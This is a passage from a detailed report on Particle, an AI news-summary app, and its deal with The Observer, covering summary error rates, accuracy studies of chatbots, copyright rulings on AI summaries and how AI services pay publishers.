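These advantages come on top of whatever Particle pays. The last could matter most to The Observer, because an article that appears in the feed on its own doesn't need four other outlets to cover the same event. Make Tech Easier saw full articles from Reuters, the French news agency AFP and Fortune there. It isn't clear how Particle chooses them, or whether The Observer, as a partner, takes priority in the list of sources over a broadcaster the reader follows. Beykpour's account to Twipe suggests that the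 reader's choice takes priority.

The engineer enduser described the gold links and better placement as a way to send traffic back to publishers. For articles that open inside the app, they probably do the opposite, because the gold draws readers to links that keep them in Particle.

Some users do not welcome the extra prominence. By April 2026, Particle had given paying subscribers a setting that hides "Featured Articles" from the feed. These are probably the partners' full articles, in which case the app's most committed readers can now switch off one of the main benefits of being a partner.

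## How accurate AI news summaries have proved

When Particle launched its app on 12 November 2024, it wrote in a post that its technology could "detect AI problems that otherwise would occur 1 in 100 times" and cut their likelihood to one in 10,000. This seems to be the only public figure for how often the app gets the news wrong.

### What one in 10,000 would take

If Particle published 1,000 summaries a day, an error rate of one in 100 would produce about 3,650 faulty summaries a year, compared with about 37 at a rate of one in 10,000. To lower the rate that much, the checks would have to catch 99 of every 100 faulty drafts.

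If one check catches 90% of faulty drafts and a second catches 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But a second check that catches 90% of errors in general may catch a smaller share of those the first one missed, because language models trained on similar text tend to misread the same sentences. Suppose a newspaper writes that the regulator "moved to shut" the care homes in the earlier example, and the writing model takes this to mean that they have closed. A checking model that reads the phrase the same way will treat it as supporting evidence and pass the draft.

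Let *s* be the fraction of faulty drafts with a mistake that the checking model also makes. If the model passes all of those drafts and catches 99% of the other faulty ones, the number of faulty summaries published each day is 10 × (*s* + 0.01 × (1 − *s*)).

| Share of mistakes in common | Faulty summaries a day | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.6 | about 1 in 1,700 |
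| 20% | 2.1 | about 1 in 480 |
| 50% | 5.1 | about 1 in 200 |

So even a 5% overlap reduces a hundredfold improvement to a seventeenfold one. The real overlap is unknown, and Particle does not say on its help page whether it uses different models to write and check the summaries. Employees and users who report mistakes will catch some of the remaining errors, though often after people have read them.

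The launch post contains no test results, sample size or definition of an error. It's unclear whether the "1 in 100" counts summaries, single claims or only certain kinds of problem. The passage onut reproduced from Particle's later post on hallucinations has a worked example but no error rates.

Proving such a low error rate by reading summaries would take a very long time. Someone would have to check about 30,000 of them without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was no worse than one in 10,000. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Liu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to collect examples of faulty headlines. Particle may instead have tested its checks on a smaller set of drafts that it knew to be faulty, and estimated the overall rate from the results. That would be a sensible method, but the estimate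 would depend heavily on which faults were in the set.

### The Los Angeles Times and the Klan

Particle's worst publicity over accuracy came from a text it probably did not write. On 3 March 2025 the Los Angeles Times, a Particle partner, launched Insights, an AI feature for columns, reviews and other pieces with a point of view. Insights placed a piece on a left-to-right scale, summarised its arguments and listed "different views on the topic". In *A letter to readers* (2025), the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, wrote that more varied viewpoints would help readers navigate the issues facing the country. The paper's journalists did not write the texts or review them before publication.

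One of the first pieces to carry Insights was a column by Gustavo Arellano about Anaheim, a Californian city that had removed Ku Klux Klan members from its council a century earlier. Insights added a note that local historical accounts occasionally framed the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to changes in society, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". According to another note, critics argued that attention to the Klan's past distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. The newspaper took Insights off the column a day after the launch but kept it on other pieces, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

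Several outlets reported that the AI had defended the Klan. Arellano pointed out on 7 March that the coverage had left off the last four words of the AI's note, which can be read as a criticism of the accounts it describes. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reported that the managing editor, Hector Becerra, told a staff meeting in April that the note did not defend the Klan, but that its backward phrasing had led people to misread it as too soft. Becerra had an interest in playing the episode down, but Futurism, which was scathing about the notes, also thought their claims were not exactly wrong.

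If that is right, a check that compares a text with its sources might well have passed the note. The fault was in asking the software to find opposing views for a column against the Klan, since few such views are worth printing. Particle's "Opposite Sides" feature runs less of this risk because it summarises what outlets on each side have reported.

TheWrap, drawing on the newspaper's own explainer, reported that Particle supplied the political ratings and that the paper used Perplexity to identify the ideas in an article. On its blog, Particle announced only the ratings. The Daily Beast and Futurism both linked the opposing views to Perplexity, but Vice credited all of Insights to Particle. *LA Times AI defends the Ku Klux Klan* (Weisberger, 2025) did the same, in a sentence almost identical to The Daily Beast's except for the company's name. Most likely, The Daily Beast first named Particle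 and corrected itself after others had copied the mistake. Stories that blame Particle for the Klan note are therefore almost certainly wrong.

Particle produced the ratings. In April 2025 Insights labelled a column by Matt K. Lewis "center-left", according to *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Click2Houston. Lewis calls himself a Reagan Republican and once worked for Tucker Carlson's Daily Caller. He guessed that the software had reacted to his criticism of Donald Trump, and thought the label showed how little such labels mean, although he liked the counterarguments. Particle rates the article rather than its author, so "center-left" is not clearly wrong. But if Lewis guessed correctly, the software mistook criticism of Trump for a position on the political spectrum.

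Becerra's remark that people had "moved on" caused further confusion. He was referring to a "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had wanted but the paper never launched, and TheWrap added a note explaining that Insights was still running. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights* page still described the feature in the present tense in July 2026.

### The broadcasters' study of 2025

Much more systematic evidence, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), came out in the same week as the Observer deal. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked on the study with 22 broadcasters, including the BBC, across 18 countries. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?",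 and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists graded the answers, including 2,709 to the shared questions. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed to the broadcaster opinions it hadn't expressed. An issue was "significant" if it materially affected the aspect being graded. For accuracy, that meant an error that could materially mislead the reader, while a minor error counted only as "some issues".

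At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Gemini's problems were mainly with sourcing, and all four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

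Simple, settled facts caused few problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing. Quotations were also a problem. Asked about a strike by Birmingham's bin workers, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently made up two more.

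Particle's page on the study is a small test of its own summaries. The visible bullets in *Global Study Finds AI Assistants Misstate News in Nearly Half of Responses* match the published figures, but the headline slightly overstates them. The 45% could include answers that had every fact right but no working link, and only 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Particle's check had failed its wildfire headline for a comparable oversimplification. The EBU itself announced that AI "routinely misrepresents news content", so the exaggeration may have come from the source material.

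The study has limits. The broadcasters were judging how AI companies treated their own work while complaining about unauthorised use of it. They did not grade human-written news in the same way, so the study cannot show how much worse the assistants were than human reporters. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier round in December 2024 to 37% in this one, but the samples contained only 362 and 237 answers.

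These results are now out of date. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-4o and the free version of Gemini used 2.5 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

### Tests from 2026

According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, which suggests that it had no newer ones. Other organisations have since run tests with different questions.

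NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. One question, described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that chatbots mostly did well on the other questions too, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

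The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models repeated false claims about AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels, both before and after it had published articles about those claims. For a longer test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive civic subjects. But some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere. An American app seeking British readers could easily make that second mistake.

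Chatbots have probably improved since the EBU study, but the three tests used different questions, so their results can't show by how much. Both the EBU and Full Fact found that chatbots had trouble telling current information from old.

### From chatbots to aggregators

A chatbot has to work out what the user wants, search the web, choose among the results and write an answer. Particle's software only has to summarise a group of articles about one event, from outlets that employees have approved, so it should avoid many of the errors in the EBU study. If every article in the group dates from today, it is unlikely to rely on outdated information and name a dead pope as the current one. It also can't easily cite an irrelevant page, because the articles listed under an overview are the ones it used.

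Other errors by AI assistants are directly relevant to Particle. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants combined articles published at different times into misleading accounts, and Particle's software also has to merge Sunday's reports with Monday's. A model can also misreport the right article. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, they had begun reinvestigating while the appeal was still going on. The BBC's reviewer thought this unfair enough to the police to prompt an editorial complaint.

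The EBU's appendix allows a rough count of such cases, because journalists who found a significant inaccuracy also recorded whether the assistant had misreported their own organisation's work while citing it. Across the four assistants, this happened in 288 answers, or about 11% of the total. This is the closest figure in the study to an aggregator's error rate, but the comparison is loose. The figure is too low because it leaves out distortions of other publishers' work, but summarising a fixed set of articles is also easier than answering a question from the open web. Even so, 11% makes Particle's starting point of one error in 100, before any checks, look optimistic for models of late 2024, unless Particle was counting something narrower.

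The search summaries in NPR's test may resemble Particle's overviews more closely than the chatbots' answers do. Software writes both in very large numbers, which is a strong reason to use a fast, cheap model. Particle's question feature is itself a chatbot, so all these tests apply to it more or less directly.

### Correcting summaries automatically

Vladika and colleagues tested two self-correcting systems on news summaries that contained hallucinations, using evidence from three search engines. The short extracts that search engines show under each result helped, as did a few worked examples in the model's instructions. The researchers also found that G-Eval, a method in which a language model grades a text, agreed closely with human graders.

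That last result helps Particle's case, because the Reality Check also relies on a model to judge whether a summary is faithful. But a model can show close agreement overall and still miss a few kinds of error, and at an error rate of one in 10,000, those make up most of the errors that remain. Evidence from search engines may also come from worse sources than the ones Particle selected.

Another approach is to prevent errors in the first draft. In *NewsLensAI*, Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh describe a system that picks out names and other key facts from the source articles, then instructs the model to build its summary around them. This should make invented people and places rarer. It would do less to prevent mistakes like the one in the EBU study, where ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to Volodymyr Zelensky. Zelensky's name could easily appear in an article about Ukraine,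 and a list of names does not show who said what.

### The choice of sources

Checking a summary against its sources cannot make up for unreliable sources. Media Bias Fact Check argued that Particle did not consistently vet outlets for credibility and that its summaries might inherit those outlets' framing. It objected to The Blaze as a source for a story on deportations. In a story about the arrest of Vance Boelter over the shootings of Minnesota lawmakers, it found sources from both the left and the right, but more from the left.

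Particle does not seem to have replied. Its general policy is to vary the sources of political stories, as Beykpour also told IBM. Particle describes its material as the work of journalists at "reputable news organizations".

These two aims conflict. An app that wants to include the populist right in its political stories will have trouble finding outlets there that Media Bias Fact Check rates highly, and leaving those outlets out would bring complaints of bias. The criticism also rests on very few examples, and the site's ratings are judgements that people dispute. Including The Blaze is defensible in a feature that compares how the two sides cover a story, but less so in the overview, where readers can't tell which outlet a bullet point came from.

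### Who answers for a blended error

Suppose two publishers correctly report different facts about a care company. A broadcaster reports that the regulator will inspect 12 of its homes, and a newspaper mentions that the regulator closed another one two years ago. Particle's overview combines the reports and says that the regulator has closed 12 homes. Neither publisher made this mistake, and neither can correct it, because the sentence exists only in Particle's app.

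Particle wrote and published the summary, so the care company would presumably complain to Particle first. On its help page, Particle promises to remove or regenerate faulty summaries but does not mention telling people who have already read them, whereas a newspaper would normally print a correction.

Readers may blame The Observer as well as Particle for errors. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors, and people held both the AI company and the news brand responsible. The Observer's name would appear just below the false bullet, with the gold link that partners get. The Los Angeles Times said its editorial staff had not created the Insights texts, but the headlines still named the newspaper.

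Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when AI generates text that informs the public. The requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, an exemption that Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) examines. For readers in the EU, Particle would therefore have to label its overviews, or have them reviewed by a person and take editorial responsibility for them. The rule does not determine who is liable for a false statement, and it does not bind Particle in Britain. The contract with The Observer may settle how the two companies share responsibility there, for instance by letting the newspaper require Particle to withdraw an overview. Neither company has said whether the contract does this.

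## Why AI services pay publishers and how the payment is worked out

Copyright protects the wording of a news report but not the facts in it. If The Observer reports that managers at 12 care homes falsified staffing records, anyone may repeat the finding in their own words, even for profit. AI services still pay publishers, partly because the law on AI summaries is unsettled and partly because publishers have more to sell than permission to summarise their reporting.

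### British law

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 forbids copying a work, or any "substantial part" of it, without permission. British courts judge whether a part is substantial more by its quality than its length. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held in the Infopaq case that copyright could protect an 11-word extract if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Appeal applied that reasoning in 2011 to Meltwater, a monitoring service that sent its clients headlines and short extracts from newspapers. The court agreed that a headline could be a literary work in its own right and that the clients needed a licence.

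An overview that repeats an Observer sentence word for word could therefore infringe copyright in Britain, but one that restates the facts in new words probably would not. The Act also lets people use others' work to report current events if they credit the source and the use is fair. An app that competes with newspapers for readers would struggle to show that its use is fair, because the courts give commercial competition a lot of weight.

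The software also has to copy the whole article before summarising it, which raises a separate problem. Britain's exception for computer analysis of text covers only non-commercial research, which Particle is not doing. But the Act applies to copying in Britain, and Particle may do all of its copying elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI, but dropped its claim over training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. No British court appears to have ruled on AI summaries of news.

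### American rulings on AI summaries

In April 2025 US judge Sidney Stein permanently dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom, over detailed summaries of its articles by ChatGPT and Copilot, usually in bullet points. The opinion (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) applies the usual test of whether an ordinary reader would conclude that someone had copied one text from the other. When a work mixes facts with original writing, only the original elements count. Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

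This is the most helpful ruling for Particle so far. Particle's overviews are also bulleted lists of facts, and they usually combine reports from several outlets, which takes them further from the wording of any one article.

Stein also dismissed the newspapers' "hot news" claims. This American doctrine, which dates from a 1918 Supreme Court case, gives publishers some protection for facts while they are fresh. It applies only if a competitor free-rides on their work, selling the news as though it had gathered it itself, in a way that threatens the existence of that work. Stein relied on an earlier appeal ruling about an aggregator that summarised banks' share recommendations and credited the banks. Particle lists its sources under each overview, so it would have much the same defence.

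Seven months later, a judge of the same court let a claim over summaries go ahead. Fourteen publishers had sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose language model, Command, can search the web and write answers from what it finds. They included the Guardian and two publishers that license their work to Particle, The Atlantic and the Los Angeles Times. The publishers submitted 75 examples, 50 allegedly of verbatim copying and 25 of copying mixed with close paraphrase (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). In one, Command had reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes.

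Cohere argued that its summaries put facts into new sentences and copied very little of the publishers' expression. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument on 13 November 2025. She agreed that Cohere was free to republish the facts, but found that the examples of its summaries went well beyond that. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's account of the ruling, *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), she declined to set an amount of copying below which a claim must fail.

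Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Ross (2025), in *Court Rules AI News Summaries May Infringe Copyright*, shared a commentary that called it one of the first major decisions to sustain a claim over summaries that are not verbatim, and warned developers of news apps that summaries could still infringe. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) pointed out that McMahon had relied on examples that copied whole paragraphs, although Cohere may have been talking about its other summaries. The second reading seems better. The summaries before Stein shared only facts with the articles, while the outputs before McMahon shared paragraphs, so the two decisions are quite consistent. Particle faces less legal risk as long as its model doesn't copy sentences.

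McMahon also ruled only on whether the publishers had a case worth hearing. The two sides were still gathering evidence in June 2026, when a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom AI policies (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*). Motions asking the judge to decide the case without a trial are due on 18 December 2026 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*). Cohere may well argue then that the publishers' investigators had to break its terms of service to get the damaging outputs and that ordinary users would never see them.

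Neither ruling decided whether an AI company may copy articles to summarise them. Cohere had not challenged the publishers' claims about training or live retrieval, according to News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*. Stein has yet to decide this question in the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The companies rely on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. In their reply of 23 October 2026, the publishers argue that a chatbot that draws on an article to give people the news serves the same purpose as the article, so the copying is not fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The question of copying matters more to Particle than the argument over bullets, because its whole business depends on retrieval use.

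The law on AI training is also unsettled, Williams (2026) reported in November in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The Third Circuit, an appeals court, ruled this autumn against a defunct legal research company that had used material from a rival's database, Westlaw. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* stresses that the judges took care to say it was not a generative AI case.

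Services that pass on full text are in a much weaker position than those that only summarise. In November 2026 the New York Times and three other papers sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine. Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, reported that when the Times tested Brave's data service for developers, the service returned 1,291 of the 1,295 words of one Times story.

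### What a licence adds

A licence removes most of this legal risk. For a small company, that may be reason enough to pay for one, since a lawsuit could ruin it even if it won. An executive at ProRata, an AI company that shares revenue with publishers, has called the big AI firms' contracts "get out of jail deals". ProRata competes with those firms for publishers' goodwill, but the description probably fits some of the contracts.

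A licensed feed also has practical benefits. Software that reads public web pages gets only what the publisher shows to everyone, and The Observer has had a paywall since November 2025. According to Parallel (2026), a company that sells web access to AI developers, 79% of major news sites also block at least one AI crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages). A licensed feed avoids both obstacles. It delivers the complete care-home investigation as soon as The Observer publishes it, with the headline, byline and text already separated, so Particle does not have to find the page and strip out the menus and advertisements.

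Letting users read a publisher's articles inside the app requires a licence in any case. A contract also sets terms for resolving the matter if the model accidentally copies a partner's sentence too closely. Without one, a broadcaster might go to court.

Money isn't always a publisher's main reason for signing. One executive said in Digiday's *The pros and cons of different AI revenue models for publishers* that a deal with OpenAI had gone through because it promised meaningful attribution, which the executive expected to be worth far more than the fee in the long run. But publishers already doubted in 2025 that links under AI answers bring in readers.

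### Flat fees

Under the contracts of 2023 and 2024, AI companies mostly paid publishers a fixed sum. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others, and with the Guardian around the same time. Digiday reported in spring 2025 that publishers were getting between $1 million and $5 million a year. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and The Times, got far more, up to $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products.

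A publisher with a flat fee knows what it will earn and can hire people based on that income. It also doesn't have to trust the AI company's count of how often people used its work. But the fee may turn out to be too low. If ChatGPT uses a newspaper's articles to answer ten times as many questions in the third year as in the first, the newspaper gets nothing extra until it renegotiates.

Publishers complained more about how hard it was to get such a deal than about the deal itself. Negotiating one can take six to nine months, according to the head of the News/Media Alliance, and small publishers often don't get a reply. By 2025 even larger publishers found OpenAI less eager to make deals. One executive described talks that sounded promising, changed direction twelve weeks later, resumed and then ended without a deal. Publishers that did sign couldn't tell whether the terms were good, because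 the contracts were secret.

Some AI companies still pay publishers flat fees. Press Gazette reports that in 2026 News Corp signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, the same maximum that OpenAI pays News Corp. For publishers with that much bargaining power, few alternatives are better than a large fixed sum.

### Shares of revenue

The alternative that spread in 2025 was to give publishers a percentage of what the AI service earned. Perplexity had tried this in July 2024. Nieman Lab listed Time, Der Spiegel and Fortune among the first six partners. When an advertisement appeared beside an answer that cited a publisher, the publisher could receive up to 25% of the revenue from that advertisement.

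ProRata offered a simpler bargain. It runs an AI search engine called Gist that answers only from licensed articles, and it promised publishers half of its revenue. Tobitt (2025), in *Prorata*, explained that the company paid nothing upfront and gave every publisher the same terms. Its software estimates how much of each answer came from each source and divides the publishers' half accordingly. If an answer earned ten cents in advertising and drew 60% of its content from The Observer, 30% from Reuters and 10% from a broadcaster, the three would get 3 cents, 1.5 cents and half a cent. (Digiday described a slightly different rule a few months earlier, with at most 5% for each citation.)

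Half is a generous share, but there was very little revenue to divide. Digiday's *Boston Globe, Future, Vox Media join ProRata's generative AI licensing model* reported that Gist had about 36,000 visits in April 2025. ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, said it had 100,000 visitors in May. If each of those visitors brought in ten cents of advertising, which may be optimistic, the publishers' half would be $5,000 for the month, or $10 for each of the 500 publications that had signed up by then. Gross was counting on publishers to put Gist on their own websites, where it would reach far more people.

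Perplexity's second attempt, Comet Plus, came in August 2025. It cost $5 a month, and publishers would get 80% of the subscription revenue, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut*. Perplexity would keep the rest for computing costs. To start the scheme, it set aside $42.5 million, partly from its more expensive subscriptions, which also included Comet Plus.

Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works* says a publisher earns money when someone visits its site in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, when an answer in Comet cites its work, and when Comet's AI assistant uses its work to complete a task. Payment for the assistant's use was new, since publishers had rarely earned anything from software that reads on a person's behalf. Perplexity did not disclose how much each kind of use counts for, and its head of publisher partnerships, Jessica Chan, said the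 details were specific to each partner. A publisher therefore can't check its payment without relying on Perplexity's own figures.

Take a month in which 100,000 people pay $5 each. That comes to $500,000, and 80% of it is $400,000. A publisher with 1% of the measured use receives $4,000. If Perplexity gave up its own share entirely, the publisher would get only $1,000 more. If a million people subscribed, it would get $40,000. So the 80% in the headlines matters much less than the number of subscribers, which Perplexity does not control and the publisher controls even less. (Perplexity would not tell Digiday how many people used Comet.)

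At $1.33 to the pound, $4,000 a month would be worth about as much to The Observer as 250 full-price digital subscriptions. Comet Plus would need about 2.1 million subscribers for the same 1% share to earn $1 million a year, the low end of the flat fees that Digiday reported. The Observer set out to publish eight to 12 stories a day, so 1% would be a large share for it.

The $42.5 million pool was more attractive in the short run because it was available at once. Comet Plus would need about 885,000 people to subscribe for a full year to produce that much for publishers. In effect, Perplexity was subsidising the scheme until enough people subscribed.

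### Markets that charge for use

Both kinds of deal are between one publisher and one AI company. In 2026 Microsoft and Parallel each opened a marketplace meant to save publishers and AI developers from having to negotiate one-to-one.

Similar ideas had existed for a while on a smaller scale. TollBit, which Particle has also worked with, stops an AI crawler at the publisher's site and offers it the page for a fee the publisher sets. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has tested a very similar system called Pay Per Crawl. Both charge for each visit, whether or not the page turns out to be useful.

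*Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web*, which Microsoft published in February 2026, introduced the company's Publisher Content Marketplace. Publishers set their terms, AI developers choose what to license for retrieval use, and Microsoft reports to publishers how developers used their work. Microsoft said publishers would be "paid on delivered value" but did not explain how it would measure that value. The marketplace was still a pilot, which the Associated Press, Condé Nast, USA Today Co. and others had helped design. Yahoo was the first outside buyer Microsoft named.

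Parallel was more specific when it launched Index in May. The company belongs to Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, and sells web search and reading tools for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people. Index uses the Shapley value, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of joint work, to estimate how much each source contributed to an agent's finished task.

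Suppose an insurance company's agent has to assess the chain of care homes, and the finished assessment is worth $12. It has three sources:

- The Observer's investigation, which would be enough for an assessment worth $8 on its own.
- A rival newspaper's article, which repeats half of The Observer's findings. Alone it would support an assessment worth $4, but it adds nothing for an agent that has already read The Observer.
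- Reuters' report that the chief executive has resigned, which adds $4 whatever else the agent has read.

How much The Observer adds depends on whether the agent has already read the rival. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging what each source adds over every possible order in which the agent could read them.

| Order of reading | The Observer | Rival | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, rival, Reuters | $8 | $0 | $4 |
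| Observer, Reuters, rival | $8 | $0 | $4 |
| Reuters, Observer, rival | $8 | $0 | $4 |
| Rival, Observer, Reuters | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Rival, Reuters, Observer | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Reuters, rival, Observer | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Average | $6 | $2 | $4 |

The averages always add up to the full $12. In practice, the publishers would share only the part that Parallel pays out, still divided into a half, a sixth and a third. A fixed price per visit would have given all three the same amount.

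The general formula does the same thing for any number of sources. If *v*(*S*) is the value of the task when the agent has only the group of sources *S*, then source *i* out of *n* gets the sum, over every group *S* that leaves it out, of

|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

Three sources make eight possible groups, counting the empty one, but 20 make more than a million, and an agent may draw on hundreds of sources (Fortune, 2026). Nobody can run a task a million times to see how it turns out without each source, so Parallel has to estimate. It also has to put a value on the task, which is easier for a legal search that a law firm pays for than for a question about the news. Parallel's launch announcement does not describe either calculation.

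The example also shows a weakness that matters a lot to an investigative newspaper. The Observer would have received $8 without any rivals, but it received $6 because a rival repeated its findings, and the rival got the other $2. If a second rival ran the same article, The Observer's payment would fall to $5.33. The formula pays more for content that is hard to replace when the agent reads it, and an exclusive becomes easier to replace once other outlets follow it up. Parallel could correct for this by tracing each finding to the outlet that published it first, but it hasn't announced any such correction.

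On the other hand, the method should pay The Observer well for reporting that other outlets don't repeat. An exclusive investigation that an insurer or a law firm needs could earn more from a few AI agents than from thousands of casual readers. Particle, by contrast, summarizes a story in its overviews only after several outlets have reported it.

Agrawal told Fortune that flat fees risk shutting out smaller publishers and AI start-ups. He has an interest in saying so, but Digiday's interviews support his point about smaller publishers. Fortune, a member of Index, also raised the concern that publishers might become dependent on another intermediary.

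### What publishers have received

Most of the publicly known money comes from flat fees and a few large contracts. Perplexity had sent cheques to publishers under its 2024 advertising scheme by the time it announced Comet Plus, but Chan would not give a total and said it was "not a humongous number yet". She thought publishers could make millions from Comet Plus, but no one seems to have published what it has paid them.

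ProRata planned its first payments for the end of June 2025, but the amounts do not appear to be public. TollBit recorded more than five million transactions in the last quarter of 2024 but would not say what publishers had earned. One of its tools saved some publishers between a few hundred and a couple of thousand dollars a month on serving AI crawlers, a useful saving but not new income. Microsoft and Parallel gave no payment amounts when they launched their schemes.

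One publisher told Digiday that the revenue shares were "totally fictional" so far, and worried that fake articles would flood TollBit's marketplace and undercut good ones. Another had broken off talks with Perplexity because the company could not answer questions about meaningful revenue. Others were more patient, mostly because joining cost them little. An executive at Mansueto Ventures, which publishes Fast Company and Inc., expected no immediate boon from ProRata but thought that even a small share of the search market would be valuable. These comments date from 2025, before the newer markets opened, and most of the executives spoke anonymously.

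Payment schemes haven't stopped publishers from suing AI companies. The Japanese newspaper companies Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun sued Perplexity the day after it announced Comet Plus. By June 2026, Press Gazette had counted about six cases against Perplexity and about a dozen against OpenAI. Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI* reports that USA Today Co., one of the publishers that helped Microsoft design its marketplace, has since sued OpenAI for training on its work without payment. Payment deals can help a publisher in these cases, because evidence that some companies pay for its articles strengthens its argument that the others are depriving it of income.

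The lawsuits could still weaken the publishers' position. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said news organisations would have to prove that chatbots used their prose, not just their facts, or that AI was diluting the market for human journalism. If they can't prove either, AI companies will have less reason to pay for permission, and publishers will have to rely on selling full text and fast feeds.

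### What Particle pays

Particle already buys full text and fast feeds. News Machines also lists the Associated Press and AFP as partners. Paying for a private feed sounds more like a fee for access than a payment per reader, though nobody has described the contracts in detail. Rebecca Ozarow, the partnerships lead, said there were "no industry standards for AI licensing". Publishers are used to syndication, in which another outlet pays an agreed price to reprint an article once, but there is no obvious price for an article that Particle may summarise, translate, simplify for a five-year-old and read aloud.

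Particle's app was free and carried no advertising when the company signed its early partners, so a share of revenue would have been worth little to them. Investors presumably funded its payments.

Particle's funding puts a rough limit on the fees. The company is known to have raised $15.3 million and has named about ten partners. If it had paid each of them $1 million a year, the money would have run out in about 18 months, even with no other expenses. Its typical fee must therefore be well below $1 million a year. The news agencies, which supply far more articles than a Sunday newspaper, probably get the larger fees.

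The terms of The Observer's deal are unknown. Particle seems most likely to pay a modest flat fee, which would suit a newspaper that can't easily predict how many people will read it in an American app. The fee would be a bad deal for the paper only if Particle became popular in Britain before the contract came up for renewal, or if the paper lost many visits or subscriptions to the app.

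## Whether people who read a summary still visit the publisher

A summary can bring a publisher new readers, or it can tell people enough that they never visit. Someone who has never heard of The Observer may see its name under an overview about care homes, open the article and come back the following Sunday. A reader who already likes the paper may learn from the same overview that managers falsified records, and not open the article. Both surely happen, so the overall effect on visits depends on which happens more often.

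Older research suggests that news aggregators bring publishers traffic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite studies in which other publishers lost traffic after Associated Press articles disappeared from Google News, and Spanish publishers lost traffic while Google News was unavailable in Spain. But aggregators mainly sent people to articles, whereas an AI summary can answer the question itself. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) says that a newspaper may become less well known and lose traffic in the long run if AI systems never name it as a source. That is plausible for a newspaper with a little-known website, but hard to measure.

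### What a visit is worth

Advertising usually earns a newspaper a few pence at most from each visit to its site. A subscription to The Observer costs £144 a year, so if one visit in 1,000 led to a full-price subscription, the average visit would bring in about 14p in subscriptions in the first year.

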